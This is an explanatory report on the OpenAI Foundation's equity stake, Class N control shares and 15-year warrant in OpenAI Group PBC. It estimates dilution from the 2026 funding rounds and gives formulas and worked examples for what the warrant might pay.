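# The OpenAI Foundation's equity stake and warrant in OpenAI Group PBC

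## What the Foundation received in October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which replaced all earlier rights to its profits with shares in the company. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and a warrant, which is a contractual right to acquire more shares later. The warrant pays only if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI's *Our structure*, the public summary of the terms, gives these figures.

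The OpenAI Foundation oversees the safety of a company it partly owns, and a committee of its board can halt the release of OpenAI's models. Almost all of its wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with about $167 billion in these holdings, according to tax filing figures from The New York Times cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If a halt hurt the share price, the Foundation would bear a large part of the loss. How concerning this is depends on exactly what the Foundation holds.

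### The nonprofit and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., with a research laboratory and no products. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." Donors gave the nonprofit $137 million in cash, according to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024). By 2019 its leaders thought that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than they could hope to raise from donations, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It capped the profits of investors and employees, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. Since the recapitalization, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary OpenAI Group.

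The Foundation's board has eight members. Bret Taylor chairs it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on it. The board appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. A 26 percent stake would not normally give the Foundation that power, which comes from a special class of shares it also holds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2026) reported in January 2026 that the two boards shared all but one member. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

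The Foundation's grantmaking is still small relative to its wealth. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), and was still hiring the heads of its main programmes the following spring.

PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. For example, the directors of a drug maker that is a PBC could sell a vaccine cheaply in poor countries and defend the lost profit as part of their job. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, instead of balancing it against other interests.

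The duty to balance is loose, since an informed and disinterested decision satisfies it unless no person of sound judgment would approve. To sue over it, stockholders must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, which at OpenAI Group's closing value meant about $10 billion worth. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that on the day of the closing Altman called a listing "the most likely path", so many more stockholders may one day be able to sue. The statute gives the general public, for whose benefit the company exists, no right to sue.

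### Shares, valuations, dilution and warrants

A share is one unit of ownership, so someone with 26 shares in a company that has issued 100 owns 26 percent of it. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation permits up to about 23.4 billion shares of all classes, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The company may have issued far fewer, so dividing its value by 23.4 billion does not give the price of a share.

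A valuation is a price for the whole company, usually inferred from what investors paid for part of it. If someone pays $1 million for 1 percent of a business, the valuation is $100 million. Similarly, the Foundation's 26 percent stake was valued at $130 billion at closing, which implies a value of $500 billion for OpenAI Group. Microsoft reported a stake of roughly 27 percent worth about $135 billion, which implies the same total.

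Money raised in a funding round becomes part of the company, so investors quote a post-money valuation, which includes that money. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a $122 billion round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which valued the existing business at $730 billion. None of these figures is cash that the Foundation could spend. They are based on the price some investors paid for some shares, and a holder who tried to sell a quarter of the company at once might get much less.

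When a company issues new shares to other people, each existing holder's percentage falls, which is called dilution. For example, a holder with 26 of 100 shares has 20.8 percent after the company issues another 25. Microsoft (2025) put its stake in OpenAI at 32.5 percent excluding the recent funding rounds; including them, it was about 27 percent. If the rounds account for the whole drop, buyers of the new shares received about 17 percent of the enlarged company. Dilution doesn't make existing holders poorer if the buyers pay a fair price, because the company gains as much value as the new shares represent.

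A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a share costs $10 now and the warrant lets its holder buy one for $100 in 15 years. If the share then trades at $150, the warrant is worth $50. If it trades at $99, the warrant is worth nothing, even though the share price has risen almost tenfold.

The Foundation receives nothing under its warrant unless the share price has risen more than tenfold. Above that level, the higher the price, the more equity it receives. OpenAI describes the amount only as "significant additional equity." It also calls the threshold a "valuation milestone" in one place and a share price in another, though valuation and share price can rise by different amounts. If a company's valuation rises tenfold while its number of shares doubles, its share price rises only fivefold. The more detailed wording in OpenAI's summary refers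 to the share price.

### From the first plan to the closing

OpenAI's first public plan, from December 2024, gave the nonprofit a much smaller role. The company argued that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would receive shares, which would serve as little more than an endowment, and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Critics of the restructuring, writing as Not For Private Gain, later described the proposed nonprofit as entirely separate, with no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

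Two state attorneys general were obstacles to OpenAI's planned conversion. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, according to its mission. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets in the state where OpenAI has its headquarters.

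On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed course, announcing in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) that the nonprofit would keep control and also become a large shareholder. In a letter to employees, which Fortune (2025) also reported, Altman said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) more directly credits "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Altman gave a separate reason for dropping the profit caps, writing that they had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but made less sense with many strong competitors.

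OpenAI promised the nonprofit a stake before putting a dollar value on it. In December 2024 it promised shares at a "fair valuation" from independent advisers. The May letter promised a large shareholding, also supported by advisers, but still gave no number. On 11 September 2025, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the stake would exceed $100 billion. None of these announcements mentioned the warrant, which appeared in the terms that OpenAI published with the closing.

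Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection and OpenAI closed the transaction. Bonta told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan. In return for not opposing it, the two officials obtained commitments on control and safety, including that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and that the safety committee would remain part of the nonprofit.

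Neither decision is an official finding that the Foundation got a good price. Jennings made fair financial treatment of the nonprofit one of her aims and hired Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, but her office's announcement contains no valuation and doesn't describe how the adviser judged the exchange. In the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), Bonta agreed not to object in reliance on OpenAI's information and representations, including that the transaction was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Neither document gives the size of the stake or mentions the warrant. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers assisted the nonprofit's board and that the board approved the terms unanimously, but its summary does not include the advisers' calculations.

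### Who owned what at closing

The percentages below are OpenAI's published figures for the day of the closing. The values for the Foundation and Microsoft are their own approximate figures, and the value for the remaining holders is based on a company valuation of $500 billion.

| Holder | Share of OpenAI Group | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | about 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% | $135 billion |
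| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |
| Foundation's warrant | no shares yet | not included above |

The first three rows add up to the whole company, so they don't include the warrant. OpenAI's explanation is that a warrant does not dilute anyone's stake when a company grants it. If the Foundation receives additional shares under the warrant, the other holders' percentages will shrink.

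Microsoft states its percentage on an "as-converted diluted basis," which counts securities that can convert into ordinary shares as if they had already converted. Microsoft says this count covers all owners, including employees and the Foundation. The Foundation's 26 percent presumably uses the same basis, since the three percentages sum to 100.

On these figures, Microsoft held a larger stake than the Foundation at closing. OpenAI describes the Foundation as positioned to become the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success, counting the stake and the warrant together, but this is a forecast. If the share price rises eightfold over the 15 years, the warrant yields nothing, and which of the two holds more will depend on whether either has sold or bought shares since closing.

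### Why OpenAI paid the nonprofit in shares

OpenAI's stated reason for the design barely changed from the first plan to the last. In December 2024 it wrote that the for-profit's success would leave the nonprofit well funded. Altman wrote in a May 2025 letter that "as the PBC grows, the nonprofit's resources will grow." At the closing, Taylor (2025) repeated the point in *Built to benefit everyone* and added that the Foundation would use the growing value of its shares to fund philanthropy. It would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience, OpenAI's term for preparing society for AI's risks.

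This is a reasonable way to fund a charity. A fixed sum would have given the Foundation no share in the company's later growth, which could be worth far more than any sum the parties would have agreed on in 2025 if OpenAI transforms the economy. The drawback is that the Foundation has nearly all its assets in one company, and ordinary shares can lose value as easily as they gain it.

OpenAI first gave this reason before it decided to leave the nonprofit in charge, when it planned for the nonprofit to hold shares, make grants and let others run the company. A rising share price is simply good for a nonprofit with that role. After May 2025, OpenAI applied the same reasoning to a nonprofit that would also decide, through its committee, whether a model was safe to release.

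The stake is large compared with the Foundation's charitable spending. At the closing value, a 1 percent move in OpenAI Group's share price changes the stake's value by $1.3 billion. In March 2026, Taylor (2026) announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

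## Reading the 26 percent stake: ordinary shares, control shares and dilution

The OpenAI Foundation holds two kinds of stock in OpenAI Group. Its 26 percent stake consists of ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with the company. It also holds special shares, called Class N common stock, that let it appoint the directors. If OpenAI Group issued enough new shares to halve the Foundation's percentage, the Foundation would still appoint every director.

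### The ordinary shares

OpenAI says all holders own "the same type of traditional stock", which gains value proportionally. If the company had doubled in value after the closing without issuing any shares, the Foundation's stake would have risen from $130 billion to $260 billion and Microsoft's from $135 billion to $270 billion. Apart from the warrant, the published terms give the Foundation nothing beyond its percentage, however large the company's profits become.

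Calling OpenAI Group's shares "the same type" is a simplification. According to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, authorizes 17.87 billion common shares and 5.52 billion preferred shares in several series. If a company is sold or closes down, preferred stockholders are commonly entitled to get their money back before common stockholders receive anything. This matters little while the company is worth far more than investors put in, because preferred stockholders then do better by converting to common stock and taking their percentage of the proceeds.

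Preferred stock held by other investors could sharply reduce the Foundation's payout if OpenAI Group's value collapsed. Suppose the investors who committed $122 billion in March 2026 hold preferred stock that entitles them to get their money back before other shareholders, and a buyer later pays $200 billion for the whole company. Those investors would take their $122 billion first, leaving $78 billion for everyone else. The Foundation would receive about $20 billion, less than half of the $52 billion it would get from 26 percent of the full price.

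### The control shares

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) quotes several clauses of the certificate and ties the Foundation's power over director appointments to the Class N shares. It mentions no minimum holding of ordinary shares, and it lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

The Class N shares also let the Foundation block certain actions. OpenAI Group needs its written approval to:

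- amend the company's corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of the certificate that states the company's mission;
- agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and sales that hand control to new owners;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create shares that can vote on the election of directors, with an exception for some uses of Class B common stock;
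- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

The Class B exception lets the company authorize more Class B shares, and issue them in acquisitions, without asking the Foundation. The exception would be unnecessary if Class B shares carried no vote concerning directors. Only the Foundation can appoint directors, so Class B holders probably vote on removing them.

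The Foundation could consent to weakening its own position. Before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights, it must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice. The attorney general can then hire experts to review the proposal and bill the Foundation for their reasonable costs, but the memorandum does not add a power to veto it.

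### When other shareholders can remove a director

The Foundation can remove directors, but so can a two-thirds vote of the shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the certificate. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which means at most two of the seven directors planned at closing.

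The Foundation would then choose the replacements, so investors could remove a director they disliked but could not choose the successor. Not For Private Gain still calls this a weakness, because shareholders could target directors who seemed too focused on the charitable mission. The replacements would presumably know why those directors had been removed.

Dilution affects the Foundation's control only in a removal vote. If each ordinary share carries one vote on removal and the Foundation votes against it, a 26 percent stake leaves the other holders with 74 percent of the votes. They need 66.7 percent, so holders of about 90 percent of the other shares must agree. That figure drops to about 86 percent if the Foundation's stake falls to 22.3 percent, and to about 78 percent if it falls to 15 percent. The Foundation could block a removal by itself only with more than a third of the votes,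 which it has not had since the recapitalization.

These are still high thresholds, especially as Microsoft's shares alone would keep the others from reaching nine-tenths. The appointment power stays the same at any of these percentages. In September 2026, after a large funding round had diluted the Foundation's stake, Not For Private Gain (2026) still listed the sole power to appoint directors and the power to remove them among the provisions in force.

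### Does anything protect the 26 percent?

No published term protects the Foundation's 26 percent stake from dilution. Investors who want to keep their percentage usually negotiate a right to buy a proportional part of each new share issue, or a right to extra shares if the company later sells stock at a lower price. Neither right appears in OpenAI's summary of the terms or in the California memorandum.

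None of the six approval rights covers an ordinary share issue either. The last comes closest, but it protects the Foundation only "in its capacity as a holder of Class N Common Stock," and a funding round that shrinks its ordinary stake leaves its Class N rights unchanged. Not For Private Gain also notes that future dilution could reduce the 26 percent. But the memorandum refers to "definitive documents" that describe the approval rights further, and an unpublished contract could contain some protection against dilution.

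The Foundation has indirect influence over share issues because it appoints the directors who decide on them. But it seems unlikely to use that influence to stop a funding round, since OpenAI Group needs the money and issuing shares at a fair price would not reduce the value of the Foundation's stake.

A right to buy shares in new issues would also have helped the Foundation little, because it had almost no cash. It would have had to buy 26 percent of the new shares in the March 2026 round, for about $32 billion, to keep its 26 percent stake.

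### The March 2026 round, step by step

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) gives the same figures OpenAI announced on 31 March, $122 billion in "committed capital" at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. If the Foundation held 26 percent just before the round and bought none of the new shares, its new percentage can be calculated in three steps.

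1. The new investors own 122 ÷ 852, or 14.3 percent of the enlarged company.
2. The earlier holders together keep the other 85.7 percent.
3. The Foundation had 26 percent of the earlier holders' shares, so it now has 26 × 0.857, or about 22.3 percent of the whole.

At a valuation of $852 billion, a 22.3 percent stake is worth about $190 billion. The round valued the existing business at $730 billion, and 26 percent of that gives the same figure. The Foundation's percentage fell by almost four points while the value of its stake rose by about $60 billion, because the new investors paid roughly 46 percent more per share than the price at closing.

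The Foundation's stake is 22.3 percent only if OpenAI Group has issued all the new shares, which it may not have. Amazon committed $50 billion, but $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law. Without that $35 billion, investors have put in $87 billion, the company is worth $817 billion and the Foundation owns about 23.2 percent of it. Its stake is still worth $190 billion, because leaving out the $35 billion also leaves out the shares Amazon would get for it.

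### Why OpenAI's figure was $180 billion

A month before the round closed, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), dated 27 February, gave a figure for the Foundation's stake that looks lower, "over $180 billion." It also announced the first $110 billion of the round. The round's later growth to $122 billion can't explain the difference, because both announcements imply the same $730 billion value for the existing business, and 26 percent of that is $190 billion.

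The figures may not conflict, since $190 billion is also over $180 billion. But a company announcing good news would more naturally have written "nearly $190 billion", so something may have lowered the number.

Rounding accounts for some of the difference. The stake published as 26 percent could be as low as 25.5 percent, and 25.5 percent of $730 billion is $186 billion.

New shares issued between October and February, for employees or acquisitions, could account for the rest. The stake would be worth exactly $180 billion if the Foundation had held 24.7 percent before the round. To dilute it from 26 percent to that level, the number of shares would have had to grow by about 5 percent in four months. The new shares would be worth about $38 billion at the round's price, which is a lot to issue in that time, though a large new reserve of employee shares could have had the same effect.

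Another possible explanation is an investment by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank had approved a $22.5 billion investment that depended on the recapitalization going through. If SoftBank invested at the $500 billion valuation, it would have bought 4.5 percent of the company. If the published 26 percent left out those shares, the purchase would have cut the Foundation's stake to 24.8 percent, and 24.8 percent of $730 billion is $181 billion.

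The match is suggestive but I would not lean on it.

SoftBank's investment dates from March 2025, when OpenAI's valuation was much lower. SoftBank may therefore have received more shares for its money, which would put the Foundation's stake below $180 billion. Microsoft described its percentage stake at closing as accounting for all owners and the recent funding rounds.

An ownership table that circulated after the March round, and that the newsletter The VC Corner discussed, credits the Foundation with 2.6 billion shares. The table doesn't settle the question, because it is labeled "estimated/reconstructed — not an official disclosure" and its compiler may simply have multiplied a round 10 billion shares by the published 26 percent.

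A stake worth $180 billion before the round would be about 21.1 percent of the company after it. The Foundation therefore probably held between 21.1 and 22.3 percent after March, counting all the new shares, or about a percentage point more without Amazon's conditional shares.

### The autumn round and the stake in December 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI was in early talks about another funding round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, summarized a Financial Times report that the company hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Some investors then cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI stocks. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported that the target was about $20 billion by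 the end of October. The valuation fell to $1.25 trillion.

Investors wired the first $11 billion on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more to follow, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the round was still open and that it valued the company at almost one and a half times the March figure, according to *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two reports are consistent, since $1.25 trillion is 1.47 times the March valuation of $852 billion.

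Reports disagree about how much money has come in. On 12 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited CNBC's figure of $15 billion, but the Financial Times still put the total at about $11 billion on 1 December. The difference has little effect on the Foundation's stake, which would fall from 22.3 percent to 22.1 percent after an $11 billion round, 22.0 percent after $15 billion and 21.9 percent after the full $20 billion.

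The uncertainties remaining from March matter more. The table below assumes that the round has raised $11 billion, that $1.25 trillion is a post-money valuation, and that the Foundation has neither bought nor sold shares. It also ignores any other shares issued since March.

| Assumption about the March round | Foundation's share now | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation held 26% before it; all new shares issued | 22.1% | $276 billion |
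| Foundation held 26% before it; Amazon's conditional shares not issued or counted | 23.0% | $288 billion |
| Foundation's stake was worth only $180 billion before it; all new shares issued | 20.9% | $262 billion |

As of December 2026, the Foundation holds about 22 percent of OpenAI Group, worth roughly $275 billion on paper. Its equity was worth $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI Group's valuation has risen 2.5-fold since the closing, but the value of the stake has risen only about 2.1-fold. The share price, which is what matters for the warrant, has also risen about 2.1-fold.

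The $275 billion figure deserves some suspicion because it values the whole stake at a price that investors paid for less than 1 percent of the company, in a round that OpenAI was struggling to fill. Faisal reports that one financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had expressed interest, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. At a valuation of $1 trillion, the 22.1 percent stake would be worth $221 billion.

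### The planned stock market listing

OpenAI said in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had not decided when to list. Altman later ruled out a listing in 2026, and by December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to the Financial Times report.

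The filing should eventually resolve many of the questions above. A company must publish its S-1 before it markets the shares, and the S-1 lists the major shareholders, how many shares they own and the rights of each class.

A listing would probably dilute the Foundation again. If OpenAI Group sold $50 billion of new shares at a post-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's stake would fall from 22.1 percent to 21.2 percent. Going public would also meet one of the conditions for Amazon to invest its remaining $35 billion. If Amazon's contract fixes the March price, that money would buy shares worth about $50 billion at the autumn price. Because Amazon would be buying below the current price, the other holders would lose roughly $15 billion in value, including more than $3 billion for the Foundation.

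The six approval rights don't mention a public listing, so the Foundation would influence one mainly through the directors it appoints. Public investors could not vote to elect directors unless the Foundation agreed, though they might be able to vote to remove them.

### A 5 percent stake for the US government

Under one reported idea, the US government would receive 5 percent of OpenAI. What the Foundation lost would depend on where the shares came from and whether the government paid for them.

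If OpenAI Group issued new shares to the government for free, the Foundation would fall from 22.1 percent to 21.0 percent. Because no money would come in, its stake would lose about $14 billion at the autumn valuation. If the government paid the full price, the percentage would fall by the same amount, but the stake would keep its value. If the Foundation supplied all the shares itself, it would be left with about 17 percent and lose more than $60 billion, the largest loss of the three. In all three cases, it would keep its Class N stock, and with it the power to appoint the directors.

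## Working out what the warrant pays

The Foundation's warrant pays nothing before October 2040, if its 15 years run from the October 2025 closing. After that, it pays only if OpenAI Group's share price is more than about ten times its October 2025 price. The payment most likely starts at zero at that threshold and grows as the share price rises above it. If so, a share price of thirty times the October 2025 price would earn the Foundation twenty times as much as a price of eleven times. OpenAI's public summary does not give the number of shares the warrant covers, so readers can compare outcomes but cannot calculate them in dollars.

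### OpenAI's wording, clause by clause

OpenAI describes the warrant in a few sentences and four bullet points. One bullet calls it "the right to buy shares at a set price," so the Foundation would have to pay for the shares.

Another bullet describes the milestone as the share price "exceeding a set price." Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI writes that the Foundation will receive more equity if the share price rises more than tenfold. Together, these statements imply a strike price of about ten times the share price at closing. OpenAI doesn't give either price in dollars.

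The warrant depends on the share price "at expiration (15 years)", so a high price in 2032 doesn't count unless it lasts until then. The further the share price exceeds the set price at expiration, the more equity the Foundation receives.

### A block of shares or a call option

Some of OpenAI's phrases suggest a block grant, in which the company gives the Foundation a fixed number of shares once the share price has risen more than tenfold. At the closing, Taylor wrote of "additional ownership as OpenAI’s for-profit reaches a valuation milestone." The promise of "significant additional equity" above tenfold also suggests a block grant.

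The bullet points describe a call option, which is worth nothing at the strike price and gains value with every dollar above it. A block grant would contradict them on two counts, because the Foundation would pay nothing for its shares and would receive the same number whether the increase was elevenfold or fiftyfold.

Two hybrids are possible. In the first, OpenAI Group could grant one block of shares when the price has risen tenfold, another at twentyfold and so on. That would explain why the equity grows with the price, but not why OpenAI speaks of a right to buy. In the second, the Foundation could have the right to buy shares at the October 2025 price, but only once the price had risen tenfold. It would then gain nine-tenths of the value of the covered shares as soon as the price passed the threshold. OpenAI uses "set price" both for what the Foundation pays and for the milestone, so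 this version works only if the term refers to two different prices.

A call option fits all four bullets and conflicts only with the word "significant", because the warrant would pay the Foundation almost nothing at a share price of 10.1 times the closing price. That word appears in a one-sentence summary, which is more likely to be loosely worded than an explanation of how the warrant works.

The choice between the readings matters most near the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the warrant covers shares equal to 10 percent of the company at closing. Those shares were worth $50 billion in October 2025 and would be worth $500 billion at the tenfold threshold. Under a block grant, the Foundation would receive the full $500 billion if the price ended slightly above the threshold and nothing if it ended slightly below. Under a call option, the same small difference in price would change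 the payment by only a few billion dollars.

### "Within" 15 years or "after" 15 years

Critics of the restructuring describe the timing differently from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain refers to a tenfold increase in value "within 15 years." The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes the Midas Project, a watchdog group, as saying the warrant activates only if the valuation rises "tenfold over 15 years," a phrase that could fit either description.

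Suppose the share price reaches 14 times its closing level in 2035 and falls back to 8 times by October 2040. The Foundation gets additional shares if the price only has to rise tenfold at some point within 15 years, as the critics describe the warrant, but none if the test is the price after 15 years, as OpenAI describes it. The critics' version is more generous, because any price that passes OpenAI's test in October 2040 also passes theirs.

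OpenAI's version is more likely to be right, because OpenAI knows the contract and gives the timing twice, as "after 15 years" and as "at expiration." That version also weakens Not For Private Gain's argument that the warrant rewards speed, since the Foundation would earn nothing extra if the tenfold increase came early.

### The formula

If the Foundation receives its gain in shares, the number is:

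new shares = N × (S − K) / S

- N is the number of shares the warrant covers.
- S is the share price at expiration.
- K is the strike price, about ten times the share price at closing.

The formula applies when S is above K. Otherwise the warrant expires and the Foundation receives nothing.

At expiration, the covered shares are worth N × S, and exercising the warrant costs N × K. The Foundation's gain is the difference, N × (S − K). If the company pays that gain in shares worth S each, it must issue N × (S − K) / S shares. With this method, called net share settlement, the Foundation does not need cash to exercise the warrant.

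If the strike is exactly ten times the closing price, the formula for the number of new shares simplifies to N × (1 − 10/m), where m is the share price as a multiple of the closing price. The Foundation receives half of N when m is 20 and nine-tenths of N when m is 100. It never receives all of N, because some of the value always covers the strike price.

### An example with 100 shares

Suppose OpenAI Group has 100 shares at $10 each, the Foundation owns 26 of them, and the warrant covers another 10 at a strike price of $100. Suppose also that nobody else buys or receives shares for 15 years. These numbers are made up, apart from the 26 percent stake and the strike price being ten times the share price.

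At a share price of $200, the Foundation can buy 10 shares worth $2,000 for $1,000. The company pays the $1,000 gain by issuing 5 new shares, and the Foundation then owns 31 of 105 shares, or 29.5 percent. At $500, the gain is $4,000, the company issues 8 shares, and the Foundation owns 34 of 108, or 31.5 percent.

The table compares the call option with a block grant of the same 10 shares.

| Share price | Multiple of closing price | New shares, block grant | New shares, call option | Foundation's share with the call option |
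|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 26.0% |
| $100 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 26.0% |
| $101 | 10.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 26.1% |
| $120 | 12 | 10 | 1.7 | 27.2% |
| $200 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 29.5% |
| $500 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 31.5% |
| $1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9 | 32.1% |

The call option raises the Foundation's percentage slowly, but each share is worth far more by the time the percentage rises. At $1,000 a share, the 9 new shares are worth $9,000, nine times the whole company's value at closing.

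As a large shareholder, the Foundation also bears part of the cost of its own warrant. At $200 a share, the company in the example is worth $21,000, with 105 shares. Without the warrant, it would have 100 shares worth $210 each, and the Foundation's 26 would be worth $5,460. With the warrant, the Foundation has 31 shares worth $6,200. Its five new shares are worth $1,000, but its original 26 are worth $260 less, so the warrant makes it $740 richer.

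### How fast the share price must grow

A share price that rises tenfold in 15 years grows by about 16.6 percent a year. At that rate, a $10 share would be worth about $22 after five years, $46 after ten and $100 after fifteen. A twentyfold rise in the same period requires 22.1 percent a year, and a fiftyfold rise requires 29.8 percent.

Small differences in the share price's annual growth rate have a large effect on the warrant's payout after 15 years. If the price grows 15 percent a year, it ends at 8.1 times its starting level and the warrant pays nothing. At 18 percent, it ends at 12 times, and the Foundation receives about a sixth of the shares the warrant covers. At 20 percent, it ends at 15.4 times, and the Foundation receives just over a third.

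OpenAI Group's share price is ahead of this pace. After the autumn 2026 funding round, it was about 2.1 times the closing price, assuming the company issued no shares outside its funding rounds. It would still need to grow to 4.7 times that level by October 2040, or about 11.8 percent a year. If the price fell back to its March 2026 level, the required rate would be 14.8 percent a year.

### Why the threshold is not $5 trillion

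OpenAI Group was worth $500 billion at closing. Because it has issued new shares since then, a tenfold rise in the share price would make the company worth more than $5 trillion.

The March 2026 round priced a share at 1.46 times its closing price, so the strike was 6.85 times the round's price. The round valued the company at $852 billion, including the new shares, so the share price would reach the strike at a company valuation of about $5.8 trillion. The autumn round raised that threshold to about $5.9 trillion.

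The Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion at closing, so if the Foundation neither buys nor sells, its original shares will be worth $1.3 trillion when the price reaches the strike. Dividing $1.3 trillion by the Foundation's percentage gives the value of the whole company at that point, which is $5.9 trillion for a stake of 22.1 percent. The Foundation's current percentage is uncertain and could be anywhere from 20.9 to 23.0, so the threshold is between $5.7 trillion and $6.2 trillion.

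The threshold will probably keep rising. If further funding rounds and employee share grants cut the Foundation's original stake to 15 percent by 2040, the company would have to be worth about $8.7 trillion before the warrant paid anything. Share buybacks would lower the threshold, because they reduce the number of shares.

So it matters whether the test uses the share price or the company's valuation. If OpenAI Group were worth $5 trillion with today's number of shares, the share price would be only about 8.5 times its closing level. The warrant would then be about to pay under a valuation test but still well short of paying under a share-price test.

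### How many shares the warrant covers

N affects the outcome more than any other missing term. The table gives the Foundation's percentage for several values of N, again starting from 26 of 100 shares and ignoring later dilution.

| Shares covered, per 100 at closing | Foundation's share at twentyfold | Foundation's share at fiftyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 26.6% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 28.8% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 31.5% |
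| 20 | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| 40 | 38.3% | 43.9% |

OpenAI says the stake and the warrant position the Foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary, but that claim does little to narrow this range. At closing, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares and the Foundation about 26%. If neither bought or sold shares, a warrant covering slightly more than 2% of the shares would put the Foundation ahead once the share price had risen twentyfold. The Foundation's tax filing values its rights to OpenAI shares at $26.8 billion, but converting that to a number of shares requires a method for valuing the warrant.

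The warrant's value also depends on whether the contract defines N as a fixed number of shares or as a percentage of the company. On the same assumptions as before, OpenAI Group now has about 118 shares for every 100 at closing. If N is fixed at 10, the Foundation would own 31 of about 123 shares at twentyfold, or 25 percent, which is less than the 26 percent it started with. If N grows with the company, later funding rounds would not dilute the warrant in this way.

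### The exact strike and the price on the day

"Tenfold" may be a rounded figure. In the 100-share example, at a share price of twenty times the closing price, the Foundation would receive 5.5 new shares if the strike were nine times the closing price and 4.5 if it were eleven times. The difference is larger closer to the threshold. At 10.5 times the closing price, the Foundation would receive 1.4 shares with the lower strike and none with the higher one.

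The contract must also define the share price in 2040. If OpenAI Group is listed by then, the price could be the close on a single day or an average over several weeks. An average would protect both sides against a brief spike or crash. If the company is still private, someone will have to estimate the price. Investors in funding rounds usually buy preferred stock, and appraisers often value common stock lower because it lacks the same protections. A price based on the latest funding round could therefore pass the test even if an appraisal of the common stock would not.

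### Payment in shares or in cash

OpenAI describes the Foundation as receiving more equity as the price rises, which fits net share settlement. If the Foundation instead paid the strike price in cash, it would receive all N shares at any price above the strike, and only their value would grow. OpenAI could be using "equity" loosely to mean value, but net settlement is also more practical. In the illustration where the warrant covers 10 percent of the company at closing, exercising it with cash would cost the Foundation $500 billion.

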